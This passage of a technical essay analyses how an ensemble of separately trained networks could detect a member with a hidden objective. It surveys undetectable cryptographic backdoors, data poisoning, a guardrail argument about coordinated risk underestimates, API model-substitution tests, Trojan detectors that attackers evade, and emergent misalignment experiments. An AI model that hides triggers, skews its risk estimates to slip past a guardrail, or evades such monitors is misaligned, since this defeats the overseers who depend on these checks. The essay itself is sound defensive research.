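An investigator can work out before training anything whether a given ensemble could detect a given deviant. Let *p* be the average dissent score of ordinary members. Over N questions, an ordinary member's observed score differs from *p* for two reasons. One is the between-run spread *s*. The other is that the sample of questions may happen to include too many or too few of those on which the member dissents, which adds a variance of p(1 − p)/N, as in an opinion poll. The total variance of one score is

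V = s² + p(1 − p)/N

A deviant has an expected score of *p* + *d*, where *d* is its excess dissent. The investigator compares its score with the mean of the other M − 1 scores, which has a variance of V/(M − 1). The gap between them has an expected size of *d* and a variance of V + V/(M − 1). Dividing the expected gap by its standard deviation gives

z = d / √[(s² + p(1 − p)/N) × (1 + 1/(M − 1))]

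In a hypothetical example with ten members, the ordinary dissent score is 5%, the between-run spread is 1 percentage point, and the deviant dissents 2 points more often than the rest.

| Questions | Noise from the choice of questions (points) | z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.90 |

The two sources of noise are equal at 475 questions, and beyond a few thousand questions there is little left to gain.

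The investigator usually has to estimate the spread from the nine other networks, so the threshold comes from a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold is 1.86 for a suspect named in advance and 3.36 for the most extreme of ten candidates. Using the second threshold is equivalent to Grubbs's test. A gap of 1.90 would barely pass for a suspect named in advance and would fall well short for one chosen because of its score.

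Because actual gaps vary around the expected one, detection power with unlimited questions is about 54% for a named suspect and 15% for an unnamed one. With 1,000 questions, it falls to about 41% and 9%. Even with unlimited questions, an unnamed deviant would have to dissent on about 9.6% of them, nearly twice as often as the other networks, to be found 80% of the time.

More members help surprisingly little. This table keeps the questions unlimited and the excess dissent at two spreads.

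| Members | z | 5% threshold for a named suspect | 5% threshold for the most extreme member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.63 | 6.31 | 19.08 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 2.35 | 4.54 |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.86 | 3.36 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.66 | 3.39 |

*z* can't exceed *d*/*s*, which is 2 here, however many members there are. When the suspect isn't named in advance, the threshold stops falling at around 20 members, because each new member improves the estimate of the spread but also adds a candidate that might stand out by chance.

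Knowing the spread beforehand would help a small ensemble more than extra members would. Developers who had already trained many ordinary networks in the same way would know the spread and could use thresholds from the normal distribution. With three members, the threshold for the most extreme member would fall from 19.08 to 2.13, and the power to detect this deviant would rise from 7% to 31%. With ten members, the power would rise from 15% to about 25%. For a large model, the developers would have to pay for many training runs just to measure the spread.

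### Where the formula could be wrong

The formula assumes that training runs are independent, but separately built systems often share errors. It also assumes that the questions are independent, so twenty paraphrases of one question don't count as twenty questions. Finally, it assumes that the deviant network has the same spread as the others.

The formula also ignores the fact that the members answer the same questions. If some questions are hard for everyone, a sample with many of them raises all the scores together, and part of the noise cancels when the investigator takes the difference. The true z is then somewhat higher than the formula gives. In an ensemble of three, it can instead be lower, because only one member can be the odd one out on a yes/no question, so a high score for one leaves fewer questions on which the others can be.

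The assumption of a normal distribution is more serious. A test with ten members needs it to reach the 5% level, because ranks alone can't get below 10%. But two of the fifty PolyPythias language-model runs went badly wrong for ordinary reasons, and such failures are more common than a normal distribution fitted to the healthy runs would predict. The real false-alarm rate could therefore be well above 5%.

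### Rare triggers

Suppose a hidden objective acts only on inputs that make up a small fraction *f* of all questions. The probability that N random questions include none of them is

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN)

If a fraction *f* of questions contain the trigger, the chance that *N* random questions all miss it is about e^(−*fN*). This chance falls to 5% when *fN* is about 3, so an investigator needs about 3/*f* random questions for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. If the trigger occurs once in a million questions, the investigator needs about three million questions.

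Including the trigger once is not enough to detect it. An ordinary network with a dissent score of 5% departs from the majority about 150,000 times in three million questions, so one more departure makes no visible difference. For a deviant that always dissents on triggered inputs and otherwise behaves normally, the excess dissent *d* is slightly less than *f*. In the ten-member example, the trigger would have to occur in nearly 5% of the questions for the check to find an unnamed deviant 80% of the time.

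A single answer can still stand out if it is extreme enough. If nine members put the risk of an accident at 99% and the tenth puts it at 1%, that question deserves attention whatever the tenth member's average score. The investigator also needs to know how often ordinary networks produce such a lone extreme answer. If each of ten members does so once in 100,000 questions, three million questions will produce about 300 false alarms.

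By the same arithmetic, a test that finds no triggered answers only puts an upper limit on how often the trigger occurs. If an investigator could recognise every triggered answer and found none in 10,000 random questions, the trigger could still occur in up to 3 of every 10,000 questions (at 95% confidence). In a system that answers ten million questions a day, that would be up to 3,000 times a day.

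### Backdoors that queries can't find

There are much more effective ways to hide a trigger than making it rare. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to decide on loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

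The backdoor construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature. The company treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. It adds to the network a small circuit that checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the network's answer, so the company can use the backdoor by signing an application. Otherwise, the network behaves exactly as before.

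Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original, even if it can query both. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved this, but most of modern cryptography depends on it. The proof also assumes a malicious trainer who holds the secret key.

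In the theorem, the investigator can query a clean copy of the suspect network. An investigator who compares an ensemble's answers has a poorer reference, because separately trained networks also disagree with the suspect for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. Against this kind of backdoor, neither adding networks to the ensemble nor asking any feasible number of questions would help find a trigger in advance.

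Looking inside the network might reveal the checking circuit, which this construction does not disguise. Goldwasser and colleagues give another construction that survives inspection of the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the prescribed procedure but replaces its random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. But the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves related limits on judging a language model from its inputs and outputs, and argues that they apply to using a Scientist AI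 as a guardrail.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a network could acquire a trigger like this without a saboteur. Kaneko considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples installs the trigger rule, then training is itself a method of learning the rule from examples. A defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and recover the rule. So training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

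Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, both the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded. When the key made the rule as hard as a standard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance. Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors avoid the limit because the secret enters through the weights or the random numbers.

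The cryptographic case seems unlikely for a hidden objective that arises by accident, because no attacker writes a secret into the weights. This argument is by analogy, since Kaneko proves nothing about accidental goals. Kaneko's defender also starts with labelled examples of the trigger, while an investigator comparing networks is still looking for the first one. The investigator can miss even a trigger with no cryptographic protection if the tests never include it.

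All these results concern finding a trigger before anyone uses it. If several members answered each live query, a backdoored network would approve the signed loan application while clean members scored it on its merits. The disagreement would be visible when the trigger was used, but it would have to stand out from ordinary churn.

### The claim that serious harm takes many errors

A hidden objective that affected a network's behavior only once would be very hard to find. Bengio and colleagues (2026) argue that such an objective would usually have to affect a Predictor's behavior far more often to cause serious harm.

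The argument depends on the guardrail around the Predictor. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the log-odds of a specified harm with and without its release. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the estimated log-odds by a set amount or more. A Predictor that steered towards the harm would therefore have to underestimate the risk of its own answers at every step that the guardrail would otherwise block. These underestimates would also have to be coordinated to keep the same plan going. The argument does not cover harms that one modest error could cause, but it does cover harms that take only a few errors if those errors are very large.

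A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. The correct Bayesian posterior is the judge of this, so the definition covers risks that the available data can reveal. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces such a Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

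This bound comes from sorting all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are still random. Training moves probability between bands and can also favour some Predictors within a band. C_bad is the largest factor by which it can multiply the dangerous share within any band, at any step. The dangerous share of every band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell, and so is the share over all bands together, however training divides probability among them. If one random Predictor in a billion were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

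The theorem is simple if we assume that C_bad is finite and small and that R_shell is tiny. Bengio and colleagues argue that C_bad is small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing steers it towards dangerous answers. They acknowledge that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

To show why R_shell might be tiny, they give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments for each user. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the probability of making all 10,000 is

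0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues warn that this is only a heuristic and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

The main weakness of the example is its assumption that the errors are independent, because a hidden objective would be a common cause of all of them. Suppose one Predictor in a million has an internal feature that lowers its risk estimate whenever a user is vulnerable, by enough to cause all 10,000 errors. The probability of the full pattern is then at least one in a million, which is vastly larger than 10^−20,000. The probability depends mainly on how often such a common cause appears, and we can't determine that frequency by counting the errors it would produce.

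An appendix to the paper treats a Predictor's deviation from the correct answers as a direction in a space with one dimension for each independent way of deviating. If all directions are equally likely, very little of a typical deviation lies in the few dimensions that matter for a given harm. For example, if 10,000 of a million dimensions matter, on average 1% of the squared deviation lies in them. By the paper's formula, the probability that at least 2% lies there is no more than about 10^−850. But random networks need not deviate equally in all directions. Bengio and colleagues note that the argument can fail if the harmful directions coincide with directions in which weights can change greatly without affecting the training loss. Nobody knows whether they coincide in a large trained network.

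The paper also suggests testing the bound by doing many independent training runs and searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. This test could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many of them, but it couldn't show that they are nearly as rare as claimed. If 30 runs produced no dangerous Predictor, and the search was sure to recognise one, the base rate could still be up to about 10% at 95% confidence.

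### Testing the direction of the errors

Checking whether a Predictor's mistakes about risk fall mostly in one direction may be a better test than counting disagreements. Ordinary mistakes should make risk estimates too high on some questions and too low on others, but a Predictor trying to get past the guardrail would err mostly one way. Bengio and colleagues don't propose this test, but it follows from their coordinated-error argument.

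The investigator asks every member for the probability of harm in many situations. For each question, the investigator subtracts the average log-odds of the other members from the suspect's, and averages these differences over the questions. A negative average means the suspect tends to rate risks lower than the others do.

Averaging over many questions can reveal small shifts that a dissent score would miss. Suppose a deviant lowers its log-odds by 0.2 on every safety question. A risk estimate of 5% falls to 4.1%, which doesn't change the yes/no answer. If the ordinary error on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.5, the log-odds on one question won't reveal the shift either. Averaged over 400 independent questions, the standard deviation of that error falls to 0.5/√400, or 0.025. With ten members and no other source of variation, z would be about 7.6, far above any of the thresholds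 for an ensemble of that size.

Ordinary networks may also err consistently in one direction. One that missed a theory of how a chemical causes harm might underestimate every risk from that chemical. The failed fine-tuning run in *Persuasion Index* identified no positive case correctly, so if "positive" had meant "harmful", it would have appeared to severely underestimate risk. Training length could also matter. The Bengio paper notes that starting the log-odds near zero (a probability near 50%) makes dangerous underestimates less likely at first. If all members start there and the true risks are small, one that trained for longer could look suspicious because its estimates are lower than the rest, even though they are more accurate.

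A simple sign test can flag an ordinary network because of a slight, harmless leaning. The test counts the questions on which the suspect's estimate is below the median of the others. If each question were a fair coin flip, a count of 59 or more out of 100 would be significant at the 5% level. But an ordinary network that falls below the median on 60% of questions would reach that threshold about 62% of the time. With 1,000 questions the threshold is 527, and the same network would reach it almost every time. Adding questions makes this version of the test worse, because it gives the test more power to detect harmless leanings.

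The comparison should therefore be with the leanings of ordinary training runs instead of with a coin. If *b* is the deviant's average shift, *s_b* the standard deviation of the average shift across ordinary runs and σ the standard deviation of the error on a single question, the formula has the same form as before:

z = b / √[(s_b² + σ²/N) × (1 + 1/(M − 1))]

If ordinary runs typically lean by *s_b* = 0.1, the 7.6 in the example falls to 1.84, and adding questions cannot raise it above 1.90. The dissent score has the same limit, because the deviant is again two spreads away from the rest. The direction test is better only if a hidden objective shifts risk estimates more than it raises the dissent score, with each measured in spreads among ordinary runs.

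Control questions could improve that ratio. A network that is optimistic in general should put all kinds of risk too low, including those that have nothing to do with whether the guardrail releases an answer. The investigator can measure its lean on the safety questions and subtract its lean on similar questions with no bearing on the guardrail. If the two leans have a correlation of ρ across ordinary runs and equal spreads, the spread of the difference is

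s_b × √[2(1 − ρ)]

With a correlation of 0.9, the subtraction cuts the spread from 0.1 to about 0.045 and raises the limit on z from 1.90 to 4.24, enough for a good chance of finding an unnamed deviant among ten. With 400 questions of each kind, z is about 3.3, close to the threshold. If the correlation is below 0.5, the subtraction adds more noise than it removes.

Good control questions would be hard to write. They need to cover the same subjects as the safety questions, or a gap in the network's knowledge of poisons, for example, will look like a hidden objective. They also need to have answers that a hidden objective wouldn't affect. The retraining experiments didn't collect estimates of harm, so they provide no value for *s_b* or ρ.

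A bigger difficulty is that even a large number of errors can be a tiny fraction of a network's answers. If the 10,000 bad judgments in the chatbot example were spread over a billion queries, they would make up one in 100,000 answers. An investigator would need about 300,000 random queries for a 95% chance of including even one, so a list of invented safety questions might miss the pattern.

The other members could instead answer recorded queries from actual use. The Predictor in the 2026 paper's design has no memory between queries, so it can't distinguish a replayed query from the original unless the input has changed. Replaying the full record would include every error that had occurred, and the investigator could examine the cases where one member rated an answer safe and the others would have blocked it. But the system would already have released those answers. Catching the errors beforehand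 would require running the whole ensemble on every live query, which would take roughly ten times the computation for ten members.

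## Experiments that compare altered models with clean ones

How well a comparison works depends on how much a deviant network's answers differ from ordinary ones, and nobody can measure that without a deviant network. Researchers have therefore altered networks themselves and tested whether the alteration shows in the answers. Auditors do this to develop checks on whether a company is running the language model it advertises, and security researchers do it to learn how to find backdoors. Their tests often succeed with a few hundred answers or fewer. But the language-model tests compare the altered network with its original version, so variation between training runs doesn't obscure the difference as it can in an ensemble.

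### How a two-sample test works

Many companies sell access to the same openly released language models through an API, which lets customers send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model. A provider can save money by quantizing the model (storing its weights less precisely), and customers may never find out. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check using a two-sample test, which takes a set of answers from each of two sources and calculates how surprising the difference between the sets would be if the sources were identical.

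In their main experiments there are 25 prompts, each a snippet of Wikipedia for the model to continue. The tester collects 250 answers from the reference model, about ten per prompt, and 250 from the API. Each answer is up to 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). For every two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token, and then computes the distance

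D = (average matches within the reference set) + (average matches within the API set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, two API answers also match at 20, and a reference answer matches an API answer at 17. D is then 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If the same model had produced both sets of answers, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

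D estimates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how much two distributions differ. Even when both sets of outputs come from the same model, D is rarely exactly zero, because language models choose their tokens partly at random. To learn how large D can get by chance, the tester draws both sets from the reference model, computes D, and repeats this 1,000 times. The test raises an alarm if the D from the actual comparison is larger than 95% of these values, which gives a false-alarm rate of 5%.

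Gao and colleagues tried the test on five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They quantized each model to several levels of precision, and also watermarked its answers by adding a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise text its model generated. The median detection power was 77.4%, but power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, Llama-3 8B, on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. The test detected each change more than half the time after one pass of training through the examples, although its prompts had nothing to do with code. This is encouraging for the hidden-goal check, since a change made for one purpose can leave traces in unrelated answers. But the test doesn't identify what changed, and here ordinary training on code was enough to trigger it.

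### Why harmless differences raise the alarm

The test checks for exact equality. With four times as many answers, chance alone produces values of D about a quarter as large, while a real difference between the models stays the same size. Given enough answers, even a trivial difference will therefore raise an alarm.

There is one exception, which comes from counting matches position by position. Suppose one model answers "hot, dry" half the time and "cold, wet" half the time, while another answers "hot, wet" and "cold, dry" equally often. At each position, both models produce the same words at the same rates, so D is zero on average, however many answers the tester collects. Other ways of comparing answers would detect this difference, but Gao and colleagues found that those methods had less power with small samples.

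*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured how often harmless differences cause alarms. It compared the MMD test with a new rank test. For each of 100 prompts, the rank test takes one answer from the API and 100 from the reference model. It scores each answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely tokens its words fall, then ranks the API's answer against the reference model's 100. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high, low or middling ranks raises an alarm.

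| Difference from the reference | Alarms, rank test | Alarms, MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B on another type of GPU | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B on another type of GPU | 5.8% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B on another type of GPU | 6.0% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B from a provider that omitted a leading space | 18.8% | 100% |

Both tests had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In the last row, a single missing space shifted every character of the answer by one position and ruined the matches. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test's alarm rate fell to 21.1%.

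Gao and colleagues compared 13 unaltered models from several developers, and the test told almost every pair apart 100% of the time. The exceptions were within Meta's Llama family, where power was about 75% for some pairs. These models differed in more than their random seeds, but in the retraining experiments, changing only the seed altered many answers. An investigator who ran the test on every pair of ensemble members would probably get an alarm for nearly all of them.

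In the earlier formula for *z*, the between-run spread is zero when the reference is the same network, so asking more questions always helps. Separately trained networks have some spread, so the investigator could still use D but would have to compare the suspect's distances from the other members with those members' distances from one another. That brings back all the difficulties of judging an outlier in a small ensemble.

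### Newer tests for language models

Zhu and colleagues also used their rank test to look for more worrying changes, including a jailbreaking instruction that the provider secretly added to each prompt. They varied the share of answers that came from the altered model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection power over that range. Average power was 86% to 90% for the jailbreaks, 39% to 64% for models quantized to 4 bits, and 5% to 13% for models quantized to 8 bits. A power of 5% is no better than chance because it equals the test's false-alarm rate.

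Two models were fine-tuned on 500 examples, using either ordinary instructions or harmful questions and answers. The rank test detected both kinds of training within the first pass through the examples, so an investigator can't use it to tell whether a model has learned something dangerous.

A more sensitive approach is to choose prompts on which the model is undecided. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the odds between two tokens are

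odds = e^(difference in scores / temperature)

where the temperature is a setting that controls how random the answers are. When two tokens tie for the top score, each has an equal chance. Suppose fine-tuning then raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1 the odds become 1.01 to 1, a change that would take hundreds of thousands of answers to detect reliably. At a temperature of 0.001 they become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model now gives the same token virtually every time. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that got more than one answer.

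They tested nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, altering each by fine-tuning it, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. For each of five border inputs, they had 50 stored answers from the original model and took three new answers from the model being tested. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that an altered model gets a higher score than an unaltered one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their method had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for the MMD test at the same cost. For models altered by a single step of fine-tuning, their method's AUC was 0.87.

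Two detectors with the same AUC can have different detection power at the same false-alarm rate. If the scores of altered and unaltered models follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to 57% power at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and an AUC of 0.61 to about 11%.

An investigator comparing separately trained networks might want to leave out unstable questions such as border inputs. These inputs also seem to be specific to each model. Chauvin and colleagues found that one model's border inputs were hardly more likely than other prompts to be border inputs for a different model. The method therefore works well for monitoring one network over time but poorly for comparing members of an ensemble.

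Providers can also change a model by accident. Chauvin and colleagues mention bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. They monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model. Their method is meant to detect any change, so someone still has to work out whether a change is unwanted.

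Access to a model's probabilities makes small changes easier to detect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports detecting a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large marketplace returned the probabilities this method needs. Another option is to have both models choose tokens using the same random numbers. *DiFR* (2025) notes that this makes the output nearly deterministic, which makes it much harder for a dishonest provider to hide a change. Neither method removes the differences between separately trained networks.

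*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by their answers to factual questions at the edge of their knowledge, including mistakes that a model makes consistently. Across 16 commercial endpoints, its test detected all 155 "economically relevant" substitutions of one model for another and raised no alarm in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (at 95% confidence). The result also shows that ordinary models make stable errors that are distinctive enough to identify them. If one member of a group of networks keeps giving the same odd answers, the cause may therefore be ordinary errors of this kind rather than a hidden goal.

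The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that two models are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the MMD test on companies that resell access to models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify a provider as honest, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

### Backdoor detectors trained on reference models

Security researchers often can't obtain an unaltered copy of a suspect network, so they train networks of their own for comparison. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained 2,048 clean networks and 2,048 with a wide variety of backdoors for each task. They gave every network the same ten inputs and trained another network, the detector, to tell the two groups apart by their outputs. This training also adjusted the inputs to make the groups easier to separate. They tested the detector on sets of 256 clean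 and 256 backdoored networks that it had not seen.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues built a second detector using only clean networks, which flags any network that looks unlike the clean ones. This is closer to the hidden-goal check, because an investigator has no known examples of networks with hidden goals. The paper reports these AUCs as percentages.

| Task and type of trigger | Clean and backdoored references | Clean references only |
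|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small patch | 99.77% | 61.63% |
| Handwritten digits, faint overlay | 99.99% | 50% or less |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, small patch | 91.95% | 63.99% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, faint overlay | 95.45% | 73.77% |
| Spoken commands, short sound | 99.90% | 87.45% |
| Spoken commands, faint overlay | 99.83% | 85.91% |
| Electricity use, altered hours | 98.10% | 94.36% |
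| Electricity use, faint overlay | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Film reviews, inserted words | 89.23% | 50% or less |

Under the same assumption of normal distributions, the first detector's average AUC of 97% corresponds to about 84% power at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The clean-only detector's AUC of 64% on one of the photograph tasks corresponds to about 13% power at the same rate. This is poor for a method with more than 2,000 clean references, when a realistic ensemble might have ten members.

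Xu and colleagues didn't explain why the clean-only detector did so well on some tasks and so badly on others. Their reference networks may have been part of the problem. They trained the references on a small fraction of the data, to imitate a defender with few resources. On CIFAR-10, the clean references were 39% accurate and the clean test networks were 61% accurate, so even a clean test network differed from the references. Members of an ensemble should match each other better because they share a dataset and a training procedure.

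The method also needs too many reference models to be practical for large networks. Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 digit classifiers in about 14 hours, at about 12 seconds each. Their detector still worked well with 128 clean and 128 backdoored references, but nobody could afford to train even that many copies of a leading language model.

The first detector performed well on unfamiliar backdoors. It scored 89% to 99.9% on trigger shapes absent from its training. It scored 93% to 99.99% on two new kinds of attack, one that rewrites a trained network directly and one that stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the network. The clean-only detector was no better than guessing on three of the four combinations of attack and task.

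A knowledgeable attacker was much harder to detect. When Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the detector, the attacker succeeded every time in training a backdoored network to get a low suspicion score. They then set part of the detector at random after the attacker had finished, which brought the AUC back to between 76% and 97%.

Detectors of this kind can also fail on unfamiliar architectures (the layouts of a network's layers and connections). In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that an established detector had an AUC of 0.98 on a familiar architecture but only 0.47 to 0.55 on three new ones. Xu and colleagues had earlier trained a detector on five architectures and tested it on a sixth, with better results of 81% to 90%. Yang and colleagues trained their detector to ignore features that reveal the architecture, and report improvements of up to 42.5%. Members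 of an ensemble normally have the same architecture, so this weakness matters mostly to someone reusing an old detector on a new generation of models.

Some backdoors change a network's behaviour even without the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) studies networks that find and label objects in pictures. It compares the frequency of each class in a network's predictions, before duplicate detections are removed, with its frequency in the training data. In a two-dimensional plot of these frequencies, the clean networks clustered tightly around the training data, and the backdoored ones lay in a separate region. Attacks meant to produce a certain label made that label more common even on pictures without the trigger.

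The hidden-goal check relies on this pattern, in which ordinary members are close together and the deviant is far away. The plot does not show a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Comparing each network with the training data, rather than with the other networks, also has the advantage that it could expose a fault they all share. However, the investigator must already know some property of the correct answers, such as how common each class is.

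The largest effort of this kind was TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches, both of which look inside the network. One searches the weights for statistical anomalies. It was fast and worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available, but it was much less effective on large models. The other works backwards to reconstruct the trigger. It was arguably more successful in the programme's competitions, but it took far more computing. Methods developed for images often failed on language, and Reese and colleagues consider detection in large language models unsolved.

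### Variation between seeds

The hidden-goal check works only if bad behaviour varies between training runs. Some evidence on whether it does comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In the best-known example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code expressed a wish to harm people.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, and repeated both with a second seed. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 for a fully aligned answer. The table gives the drop in average score due to insecure code, with an asterisk marking statistically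 significant drops.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed.

Schreiber and Goldstein call the effect inconsistent in the last three models of the table, because it was significant with only one seed. That label makes the seeds look more different than they were. Llama-3.1-70B's drop of 0.99 with the first seed wasn't significant, but it was almost as large as the drop of 1.02 that counts as misalignment in Qwen3-235B.

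The sizes of the drops give a better comparison. By a rough calculation from the table, the standard deviation was about 0.7 points between seeds and about 1.1 points between models. Neither figure is precise, because each model had only two seeds. The first also includes noise from sampling the answers, and the second depends heavily on the very large effect in DeepSeek-V3.1. Still, both the model and the seed seem to matter.

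For the two models that were misaligned with both seeds, comparing one run with the other would have been a poor check, because each could have made the other look normal. Comparing either run with one trained on secure code revealed the problem, but the researchers could do this only because they knew which data to suspect.

These runs were also less independent than members of an ensemble should be, because all the runs of a model started from the same pretrained network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs that this shared starting point matters. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answer would become. When they tried different learning schedules for one of the narrow tasks, no run learned the task equally well while staying better aligned. Both results suggest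 a common cause, which would tend to produce the same misbehaviour in every run.

The length of training can also create differences between models. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models had usually learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. The last checkpoint of Qwen3-235B without significant misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. If both runs had stopped at step 20, one model would probably have been misaligned and the other not.

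*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers were misaligned in models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data respectively. These figures show variation between datasets and don't measure variation between seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Ensemble members that all train on the same data would share such effects.

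Any measured rate of misalignment also depends on the questions. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the study that first reported emergent misalignment found a rate of 20% on eight questions chosen after the fact and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Two models with the same overall rate may therefore still disagree about which harmful things to do, and an investigator would need to compare their answers question by question to see this.

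Emergent misalignment differs from a hidden objective because the models misbehave openly, after training on data that researchers chose for its flaws. None of the experiments described here trained several networks independently and found that one had acquired a hidden objective that nobody planted. They therefore don't directly estimate the base rate of natural hidden objectives, or how much one would raise a member's dissent score.

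### Planted and natural deviants

Planted deviants are probably easier to find than natural ones, partly because researchers choose alterations that work. Xu and colleagues, for example, left one type of backdoor out of their tests on speech and film reviews because the attack rarely succeeded there. For the remaining backdoors, the attacker had put the trigger into 5% to 50% of the training examples, and it worked on about 90% of inputs or more. A natural hidden objective could be much weaker and still matter.

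The timing also differs. In the language-model experiments, researchers altered a finished network with brief extra training. Even harmless training of that kind changes answers on unrelated subjects, so the tests may partly be detecting this general disturbance. A hidden objective that developed gradually during the original training would have no earlier, clean version to compare with.

Deliberately altered models can also be harder to detect than models with accidental hidden goals, because an attacker can preserve normal behaviour. Xu and colleagues' backdoored digit classifiers were about 98.3% accurate on ordinary images, compared with 98.5% for clean ones. Attackers who know the detector can train against it, and cryptographic backdoors can remain undetected after any feasible number of queries. An accidental objective has no designer to hide it this carefully. It might also influence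 many kinds of answer, whereas a backdoor responds only to its trigger.

The TrojAI programme also found some naturally occurring counterparts to planted backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". A network may learn a misleading shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit it much like a planted trigger. Some of the detection methods also detected these flaws. But these shortcuts come from the data, so comparing networks trained on the same pictures would probably miss them.

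## Studies of errors shared by separately built systems

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that ordinary members make their mistakes independently. Software engineers tested the same assumption in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical systems safer through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions vote. Its reliability depended on the versions failing on different inputs.

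### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

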